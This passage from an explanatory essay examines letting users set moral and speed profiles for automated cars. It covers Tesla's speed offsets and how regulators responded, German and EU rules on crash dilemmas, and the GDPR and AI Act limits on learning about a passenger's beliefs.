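Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, also supports this conclusion. FSD is a "Level 2" system in the standard classification of driving automation, and Tesla stresses that the level describes how the designers divide responsibility between driver and system, regardless of what the technology can do. At Level 2, the driver is fully responsible for supervising. If the company removes the driver, it can't hand that duty to a passenger, so the obvious party to take it on is the company itself, which wrote the software and operates the taxi.

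Suppose a driverless taxi offered Maria the five profiles. If she asked for Mad Max because she was late, she would bear some moral blame. But only the company could keep the car within the speed limit as it passed a school, so her request couldn't relieve the company of that duty.

A pending petition, which NHTSA received on 23 September 2026, alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos from social media, but the petition does not establish that the taxis were speeding. NHTSA's file on the case, *ODI Resume* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab taxis. It lists no crashes or injuries and does not mention speed profiles.

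NHTSA opened the file on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* puts the deadline for that decision at about 21 January 2027. If NHTSA grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which could end in a recall. It can't attribute the alleged speeding to a driver.

### A percentage above the limit

The European version of FSD, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, makes the trade-off easier to measure. When the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave it provisional approval in April 2026, drivers could set an offset that let the car go up to 50 percent above the detected speed limit. The offset raised the maximum speed, but the car still adapted its actual speed to the situation.

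Traficom gives two arguments for allowing the offset. The software may misread a sign and drive far too slowly, and Tesla argues that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. But Traficom adds that the offset "enables intentional speeding", which it expects to be common because speeding is common in Finland.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out at exactly the distance in which a car travelling at the limit could stop. A faster car that starts braking at the same point, equally hard, hits the pedestrian at

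impact speed = √(speed² − limit²)

| Limit | Offset | Car's speed | Time saved over 5 km | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10% | 33 km/h | 55 seconds | 14 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 50% | 45 km/h | 3 min 20 s | 34 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 10% | 55 km/h | 33 seconds | 23 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 50% | 75 km/h | 2 minutes | 56 km/h |

At the speed limit, the impact speed would be zero. Evans and colleagues count a pedestrian's injury as severe from 25 km/h, so the impact speeds are above their threshold for both 50 percent offsets and below it for both 10 percent offsets. The time savings assume an open road, and red lights would usually reduce them. Including reaction time would make the collisions worse, because a faster car travels further before it begins to brake.

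In September 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, asked the EU to reject the offset, arguing that it breaches UN and EU rules (ETSC, 2026). The German transport ministry then agreed with Tesla on a maximum of 10 percent. On 3 November, RDW approved that change and a rule that the offset returns to zero every time the car starts, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026).

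The reset may matter as much as the lower maximum. An American driver who selects Mad Max one morning because she is running late gets it again the next day unless she changes it, so her choice for one drive becomes a lasting preference. A European driver has to choose again on each trip. For a choice that breaks the law, the European design seems better, because being late is temporary and a forgotten setting puts other people in danger.

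ETSC also objects to a second function, Contextual Max Speed, when it uses the speed of surrounding traffic to decide how fast the car may go. In its submission, Tesla analysed 708 samples of European driving in which the car had exceeded the detected limit. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. The car was therefore keeping pace with other drivers, but their speed may not have been safe. If most cars on a road used such a function, each would set its speed partly by the others, and a few drivers in a hurry could raise the speed of them all, so Maria's car might break the limit without her ever having chosen to.

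RDW's decision also turned off other speed-related functions by default, without specifying which. Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). At least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must agree. A rejection would also cancel the approvals individual countries have already given, as *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports.

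## What German and European law lets a car learn and act on

A speed limit applies to every car, whichever profile its driver has picked. For driverless vehicles, German and European law also restricts how the software may weigh one person's life against another's. Data protection law restricts what the software may learn about its user. Lawmakers didn't have moral profiles in mind when they wrote these laws, and no court appears to have ruled on such a profile, so applying the laws to Maria's car takes some interpretation.

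### The Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of 14 members, including philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. For unavoidable accidents, they require the following:

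- Human life comes before animals and property.
- Software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical and mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved in it.

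The rule about offsetting victims is hard to apply because it seems to forbid counting lives and then partly allow it. The Ethics Commission explains the exception by comparing it to compulsory vaccination. Before an accident, nobody knows who the victim will be, so a program that minimises victims can be in everyone's interest, provided it lowers every road user's risk equally. Suppose passengers and pedestrians are equally numerous and each face a risk of 10. A program that cuts both risks to 8 passes this test, but one that cuts the passengers' risk to 6 and raises the pedestrians' to 11 fails, even though the average falls to 8.5. The commission's members still refused to allow sacrificing one person to save several, and could not agree on what to do when several people are already in danger.

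The Ethics Commission gives the example of a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead and can save them only by driving off the cliff. A human driver could decide whether to die for them, but in an automated car a programmer would have settled the matter in advance. The Commission objects that people would then no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death. A moral profile would partly answer this objection, since the decision would follow the occupant's own values, but the children have agreed to neither the profile nor the programmer's rule. The members also object that no general rule made beforehand can capture the particular situation, and a profile is as general as a programmer's rule.

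The report also distinguishes software that learns only during development from software that keeps learning on the road. In 2017, the Ethics Commission considered learning on the road acceptable only for functions that don't directly affect safety, such as adapting how the car interacts with the driver to that person's style. Gradually learning how much room Maria leaves cyclists would not qualify. A car that let her choose a distance from a range the authorities had already tested would be easier to accept.

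### Section 1e and the European regulation

These rules were only recommendations. In August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, and a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act made some of them binding. The amendment covers vehicles that drive without a driver in an approved area, so it doesn't apply to supervised systems such as Tesla's. Section 1e of the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), sets out the requirements. The vehicle must obey traffic law and have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. The system must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them further by personal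 characteristics.

A 2026 reform of the Act left the ban in place. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), changed section 1e only to admit vehicles with EU as well as German approval. Parliament adopted the bill on 26 March without further changes to that section, as the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) shows. The resulting Act is dated 12 May.

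EU requirements therefore matter on German roads too. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the same ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. It adds that the car must not put the protection of its occupants above that of people outside it, and that it should take road users' vulnerability into account. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment made in March 2026, added requirements for automated valet parking but did not change these provisions.

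Neither text settles whether a car may sacrifice one person to save several. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) calls the German regulation of such dilemmas ambiguous.

Both texts leave little room for momentary judgements. Suppose a broken-down van blocks Maria's lane, and her driverless car could pass it only by crossing a solid line. Under section 1e, the car must put itself into a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can approve it. Maria has no say in the decision. The European Commission's regulation does require a way for occupants to request a stop, but it guarantees them no other driving instruction.

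### Three preferences under these rules

Suppose Maria's profile contains three preferences: she would save the young before the old, she would protect her own family first, and she likes to give cyclists more room.

| Preference | In an unavoidable crash | In everyday driving |
|---|---|---|
| Save the young first | forbidden | the car may slow down near children because they are less predictable |
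| Protect her own family | forbidden at the expense of people outside the car | the car may drive more gently when her children are on board |
| Give cyclists more room | the car should consider their vulnerability anyway | allowed where the road has space |

The simplest way to enforce the ban on age is to set the weight for age to zero when the car decides. If Maria's profile gives every life a weight of 0.8 and every child another 0.4, the car would favor a child over an adult by 0.4. Setting the age weight to zero removes that difference, so the car needs some other rule, such as braking in its lane. Weights for stand-ins for age, such as a pedestrian's height, must also be zero, because they would bring the preference back.

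Removing age from the model before it learns doesn't work if the questions still vary people's ages, because age would still influence the other weights. It would be better to ask only about adults, which would also keep the user's views on age out of the profile.

Protecting her family is more complicated, because the European regulation seems to set a maximum of 0.5 on the passenger's weight *a* in the ethical knob of Contissa and colleagues. A higher value would count a person inside the car for more than a person outside. The regulation doesn't set a minimum, so Maria might be allowed to choose 0.3 when she travels alone. But the car would then accept a 40 percent chance of killing her to avoid a 30 percent chance of killing a pedestrian (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 against 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). An authority could object that such a system isn't designed to reduce harm.

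A car that counts everyone equally might still favor her family because of its size. Suppose swerving gives each of four occupants a 10 percent chance of dying, and staying on course gives one pedestrian a 30 percent chance. The car stays on course because that leads to 0.3 expected deaths instead of 0.4. It would do the same for four strangers. The Ethics Commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people favors swerving if the pedestrian counts as uninvolved.

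A human driver who killed a pedestrian to save her own child might escape punishment in Germany. Section 35 of the Criminal Code can excuse someone who acts unlawfully to save themselves, a relative or another person close to them from immediate danger. Paulo and colleagues explain that such an act remains illegal even when it goes unpunished. The excuse is unlikely to cover a manufacturer that makes the same choice in advance.

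The preference about cyclists is the easiest to act on. German traffic rules require drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. Maria's profile could raise these distances when there is no oncoming traffic, but couldn't lower them. If other limits work the same way, a lawful profile would mostly record how much more consideration she wants to show than the law requires.

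### The authority of a widely held preference

The ban on using age may look undemocratic, because saving the young was one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. The usual defence is that what people prefer can differ from what is right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that a description of behaviour doesn't by itself imply anything about ethics. For example, the fact that few people are honest doesn't make dishonesty ethical. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences we observe, but that premise would also have justified slavery in societies that accepted it.

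They apply the argument to the Moral Machine and to the model that Richard Kim's group fitted to it. The model is not wrong as a summary of what people prefer. But if a society values the members of some minority less, and carmakers build its preferences into cars, the cars would protect those people less. Designers can prevent this by leaving ethnicity out of the questions, but that is already an ethical decision. The remaining weights then describe the society incompletely, and nobody has checked whether they are morally acceptable.

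When the risk is Maria's own, however, her preference is also a form of consent, though her profile can't count as a cyclist's consent. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker leave room for treating her preference this way, since they think principles such as respect for autonomy need facts about what people actually want.

Paulo and colleagues defend a larger role for public preferences against the philosopher John Harris, who dismissed the Moral Machine as useless because votes don't determine what is right. They accept that majorities can be wrong, but point out that philosophers can be too, and that studies have not found philosophers' intuitions to be more reliable than other people's. In a democracy, the public's preferences may also change the law, as long as the new law respects constitutional rights. A population that is 70 percent elderly should not be able to vote to sacrifice the young, but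 a majority's preferences should be considered when they don't target a minority. There is also a practical reason to consider them, since people may refuse to accept cars whose rules they find repugnant.

The law and the public disagree less about age than the Moral Machine suggests. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which made clear that somebody would die, 61.1 percent wanted the car to treat young and old equally, and 38.8 percent wanted it to save the young. Paulo and colleagues caution that respondents may have understood "equally" in different ways, for instance as ignoring age or choosing at random. When the choice was between more and fewer lives, 81.6 percent still wanted to save more. Public opinion might be most useful on whether to save more lives, because the law leaves that question open.

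This defence supports consulting the public about a rule for everyone, such as a mandatory ethics setting. It doesn't extend to Maria's private profile. A parliament can impose risks on a pedestrian partly because the pedestrian had a vote, but nobody outside Maria's car had any say in her answers.

### Whether a moral profile reveals beliefs

Data protection rules apply even to a profile that the car may lawfully act on. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting their preferences or behaviour. Learning a user's moral weights clearly fits this definition. Article 9 forbids processing data that reveal certain sensitive facts, including health and "religious or philosophical beliefs", unless an exception applies. For a carmaker, the most realistic exception is the user's explicit consent.

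An answer can reveal a belief without mentioning it. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data from which somebody can deduce sensitive information. The case concerned officials whose partners' names could disclose their sexual orientation. In 2023, the court added that Article 9 applies whether or not the deduction is correct, so a carmaker couldn't avoid it by arguing that its estimates are uncertain.

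It is less clear what counts as a philosophical belief. The European Court of Human Rights, interpreting a similar term, has required views with a certain seriousness, coherence and importance. Someone who consistently refuses to let a car kill one person to save five, on the ground that nobody may use a person as a means, probably meets that standard. Someone who likes to leave cyclists 180 centimetres doesn't. The data in the systems described so far would probably fall on different sides of the line:

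| Data | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Following and passing distances | ordinary personal data |
| Thirteen answers about whose life to save | sensitive if they reveal a principle or a religious conviction |
| Scores for idealism and relativism, as in Exosoul's first survey | probably sensitive |
| "Injured" or "pregnant", as in RobEthiChor | sensitive, as health data |

The last row is the clearest, and it affects the negotiating robots more than the question of belief does. A car that sends information about its passenger's pregnancy to a stranger's car discloses health data, whether or not the passenger's moral preferences count as philosophical beliefs. For the crash questionnaire, a cautious company would assume that Article 9 applies.

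### Consent, access and automated decisions

Consent under the GDPR must be free, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Maria's car therefore has to work without a profile, using a standard setting. In 2017 the Ethics Commission had similarly asked for real alternatives for people who refuse to share data, and for factory settings that prevent any data collection not needed for safety. Maria's consent also doesn't cover her brother if he borrows the car and the software learns from his driving.

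The right of access entitles a user to a copy of her data, including the weights the software has inferred. The GDPR requires this information to be intelligible, so a copy of a user embedding wouldn't be enough, but a few named weights with examples might be.

She can also have inaccurate data corrected. This is simple if the software recorded the wrong answer. But if it correctly recorded six answers out of eight and inferred a weight of 0.87, no document exists to check the weight against. Her own considered statement about her values is probably the best evidence, so the car should let her replace the estimate. The right to take data to another company covers the answers she gave but probably not the weights inferred from them, so a new carmaker might have to estimate them again.

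Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A car's decision to move 20 centimetres to the left hardly qualifies. A decision that kills the passenger might, but the article's safeguards, such as the right to human review, can't be used in the second available and come too late afterwards. The article is better suited to decisions that other companies make using the profile of the user's moral preferences.

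Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act also requires manufacturers to inform a vehicle's keeper in plain language about privacy settings and data processing, and requires the software to offer choices (Bundesrat, 2021). The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle. In a driverless taxi, that is the operator, so the company gets these choices and Maria has to rely on the GDPR.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the 2016 GDPR and the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, so a designer has to check which changes have become law. One proposed change would allow leftover sensitive data in the development and operation of AI if the company tries to avoid collecting such data and removes what it finds. This would hardly help a company building moral profiles, because it collects the data on purpose.

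### Reading the passenger under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. This definition would cover a commercial version of Intent2Drive that used a cabin camera to detect Maria's distress, but not the original version, which worked from written notes.

The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and in education, and even there it allows medical and safety uses. Maria's private car could therefore read her mood, but it would have to tell her that it was doing so. A delivery company couldn't use the same system to adapt a van to an employee's mood unless it had a safety reason. These rules don't cover detecting tiredness, because the Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion.

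The Act also bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their religious or philosophical beliefs, which comes closer to moral profiling. A car would break this rule if it guessed Maria's ethics from her face, but not if it asked her about them. Learning from her driving is harder to classify, because the Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics. Drive My Way trains its embeddings by matching driving to particular people, so they are arguably biometric. If they are, using them to infer a belief, rather than a preferred speed, would be legally risky.

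The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to decide and are likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else. This ban wouldn't cover truthfully telling Maria that most owners choose a generous setting, but it might cover hiding the added danger of a faster setting from a passenger who is late.

All these bans have applied since February 2025. The Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems matter less here, because most don't apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component of an approved vehicle. Instead, the EU has to take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

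### Insurers, police and litigants

The Ethics Commission warned that analysing someone's driving style would create data that others could use for unrelated purposes. An insurer, for example, could charge more to every customer whose estimated weight is below zero, meaning they seem to favour passengers over pedestrians. With eight answers per customer, and the group norm of 0.5 and variance of 1 from the earlier example, roughly a quarter of the people who paid the surcharge would actually favour pedestrians. If the car filtered out the preference for passengers, the surcharge would be unfair even to those who held it, because they would be paying for an opinion that had no effect on the road.

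The GDPR offers some protection. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A firm that sold insurers a score of how considerate customers are towards others could fall under the same rule. But requiring consent offers little protection if customers who refuse to share their profile pay more. The Ethics Commission made a similar point about "pay as you drive" insurance, which can put pressure on people although it is formally voluntary. An insurer that has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a car's setting is selfish could ask which setting it uses, without seeing the answers behind it.

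Profiles are harder to keep from police and courts, since a company that holds one may have to hand it over under a court order. If Maria's driverless car injured a cyclist, the cyclist's lawyer might obtain her profile and find that it shows a low weight for cyclists. The court might take this as evidence of her character, even though filtered software was driving and the weight came from a few hypothetical questions.

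Vehicles already store a lot of data that investigators can use. The 2021 Bundestag bill lists 13 types, including position, speed and any commands or information that the car receives from outside. If two cars negotiated shortly before a crash, that information could include the other passenger's health. The European Commission's regulation requires a record of events such as emergency manoeuvres, along with the software version and, where appropriate, the reason for the event, but like the German list it does not mention a moral profile.

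Storing the profile on the user's device would reduce these risks. Maria's phone could keep her answers, calculate the weights and send the car only a setting, such as 180 centimetres of space for cyclists. The carmaker couldn't sell or leak answers it never received, and a taxi company would learn little about her beliefs. But police can seize a phone, and a company can still infer preferences from the settings it receives over many trips. This also works less well for a profile learned from driving, because the car's sensors collect the data first.

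For accident investigators, the car could record the setting it used and the limits it applied, and leave the answers on Maria's phone.
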